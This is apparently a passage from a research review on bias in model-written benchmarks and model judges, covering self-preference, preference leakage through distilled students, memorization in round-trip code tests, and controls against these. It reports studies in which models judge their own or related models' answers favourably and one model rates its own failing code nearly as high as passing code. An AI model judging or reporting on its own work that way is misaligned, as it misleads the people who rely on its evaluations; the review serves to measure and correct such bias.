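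In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write benchmarks in mathematics and language understanding, and found that models did better on their own benchmarks, mainly because they repeated their own mistakes. They divided each model's score by the average score of all seven. This ratio was higher on the model's own benchmark than on a human-written one, by an average of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. Wrong reference answers accounted for 67% of the effect in mathematics and 80% in language understanding, because a model that gets an answer wrong when writing a test tends to repeat the error when taking it. The choice of topics and the style of the questions explained the rest.

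The bias can grow when the same model also scores the answers. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts for translation, then translate them. When an independent program scored the translations, Claude ranked 0.09 places higher on its own texts than on the other models' texts. That advantage grew to 0.55 places when Claude scored the translations itself. The increases for Gemini and GPT-4.1 were smaller, but each of the three ranked itself first.

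Results for code are more reassuring. *DevBench*, by Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026), has 1,800 code-completion tasks written in nearly equal numbers by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Nine newer models showed no significant advantage on tasks written by a model from their own family, and their rankings on the three sets of tasks correlated at 0.91 or higher. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025), which generates security tests for code, rebuilt its benchmark with an entirely different set of models. Rankings on the two versions correlated at 0.93, and the models that wrote a benchmark had no significant advantage on it.

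Two differences probably explain much of the contrast. Both coding benchmarks score programs by running them, so they need no judge. Models also write Python much more fluently than Bemba, Aymara and the other languages that Xu and colleagues deliberately chose because the models handle them poorly. The texts generated in those languages were repetitive and easy to tell apart. The high correlations don't rule out small biases, though. In a ranking of nine models, four pairs of neighbours could swap places and the correlation would still be 0.93.

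### When a related model marks the answers

A judge can also favour a model it has never met, if that model learned from the judge's output. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this *Preference Leakage*, which is also the title of their paper. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts and trained a separate student model on each set of answers. The teachers then judged the students against one another. For two teachers a and b, the score is

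PLS = ½ · [ (W(a, a) − m_a) / m_a + (W(b, b) − m_b) / m_b ]

W(a, a) is the share of comparisons that a's student wins when a judges, and m_a is the average of that share and the share the student wins when b judges. If each student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher judges, the score is (60 − 50) / 50, or 20%.

The table gives the average scores for students based on Mistral-7B, with GPT-4o and Gemini as the original teachers.

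| How the judge is related to the model that wrote the training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself trained on the judge's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series | 2.8% |

The effect isn't universal, since the score was about zero for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Programming questions were among those with more leakage, while mathematics questions, which have definite answers, had the least. The judges could hardly recognize their students' answers when asked, so a judge's denial doesn't rule out leakage. The judges seem to respond to style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits but keep the content, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

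*Who Judges Matters*, a 2026 study of judging panels in which no model judged its own answers, also found that judges favour answers from their own model family. On average, a judge gave each token of these answers about twice the probability it gave tokens in answers from other families. Accounting for this difference removed 61% of the measured preference.

The evidence that models favour their own code is mixed. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own MBPP solutions over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time. Gemini and DeepSeek, judging the same pairs, also chose Claude's 63% to 64% of the time, so only about 11 points of Claude's preference could be favouritism. DeepSeek, which writes terse code, preferred the other model's solution in every pairing.

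A model can also overrate its own work when it isn't comparing that work with another's. In OpenCodeInstruct, one Qwen model wrote the final answers, wrote ten tests for each and rated the answers out of five. Answers that failed all ten tests still averaged 4.22, against 4.53 for those that passed all ten. Some of the tests were wrong, but Ahmad and colleagues attribute the high ratings to the model's tendency to judge its own solutions correct.

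Reliable tests make this kind of leniency measurable. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) subtracts the test result (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) from the judge's verdict on the same scale and averages the differences for each model's programs. A positive average means the judge overrates that model's code. The average can be zero even when the judge makes errors, because they can cancel out.

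### Are round-trip tests any safer?

A round trip needs no human-written description, so there is no published problem statement to leak. It also needs no judge if researchers compare the programs by running them. But the original code may still be in a model's training data. Allamanis and colleagues used open-source projects, which code models train on. *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (2024) found that models do much better on benchmark problems when similar solutions occur in their training data, regardless of a problem's length or difficulty. A model that has memorized a file can likewise fill in a missing region from memory.

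Forward lift removes successes that the model can achieve from the surrounding file alone, but not those where it recalls memorized code only after seeing the description. Memorization raises round-trip correctness but can lower lift, because even a good description adds nothing when the model can already recall the code without it.

Allamanis and colleagues deliberately use the same model to describe the code and to regenerate it from the description. If another model wrote the descriptions, a model that writes code well could fail because those descriptions were poor or happened to confuse it. Using a single model also favors models that can do both tasks.

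This is a good argument against pairing models arbitrarily, but not against having the same independent model read every description, as Ashok and colleagues did. The score then shows whether a reader that didn't write the descriptions can use them, which is what matters for documentation and for training data meant for another model. The single-model test suits questions such as whether a coding assistant can safely work from its own notes.

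The results from Suau and colleagues' arithmetic experiment allow an estimate of how much a model gains from reading its own descriptions. Let S(A, B) be the score when A describes and B reads. For two models, the average gain is

½ · [ S(A, A) + S(B, B) − S(A, B) − S(B, A) ]

This cancels out differences in how well each model describes and reads overall. Across the six pairs of commercial models, the gain from self-reading averages about half a point. The largest gain, for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5, is about 3.5 points. Self-reading seems to inflate scores only slightly, at least for arithmetic. The gain could be larger for code, which has many conventions about ranges, ties and empty inputs.

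The reader's training should also be independent of the describer. Li and colleagues found almost as much leakage through a model trained on the judge's output as from the judge itself, so a reader that is a different model may still share the describer's tendencies.

### Controls

Testing on code written after a model's training cutoff is the most direct protection against memorization. But recent public code is more likely to be model-written, possibly by a model related to the one being tested. Researchers can test on both old and new code and compare the scores. Suppose a model scores 45% on a project's old functions and 35% on functions added after its cutoff. The newer functions might be harder, so researchers should also give the test to a second model whose training data covers both periods. If the second model scores 50% and 47%, difficulty would explain about three points of the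 first model's ten-point gap, and memorization probably explains much of the rest.

Renaming functions and variables makes a memorized solution harder to recognize. But the CodeLlama models learned from versions with new names and structures and still did far better on the originals. A model can evidently still use what it learned from a familiar problem after the names change, so renamed old code is no substitute for new code. Renaming also removes information that a model might need to describe code it hasn't memorized.

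Tests should stay out of the prompt. AutoCodeBench shows the model at most three basic examples and keeps at least seven further inputs hidden. In an open-source project, even the project's own tests may be in the training data. With a round trip, researchers can instead generate new inputs for every evaluation, because the original program can supply the correct outputs.

If models write any part of the test, several unrelated models should share the work. Yuan and colleagues had models paraphrase one another's questions, check one another's answers and combine their benchmarks, giving less weight to benchmarks that disagreed with the rest. The correlation with human-written benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833. DevBench also used generators older than the models it tested. The equivalent for a round trip is to use readers from different model families and publish the scores for each reader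 separately, so that an advantage with one reader is visible.
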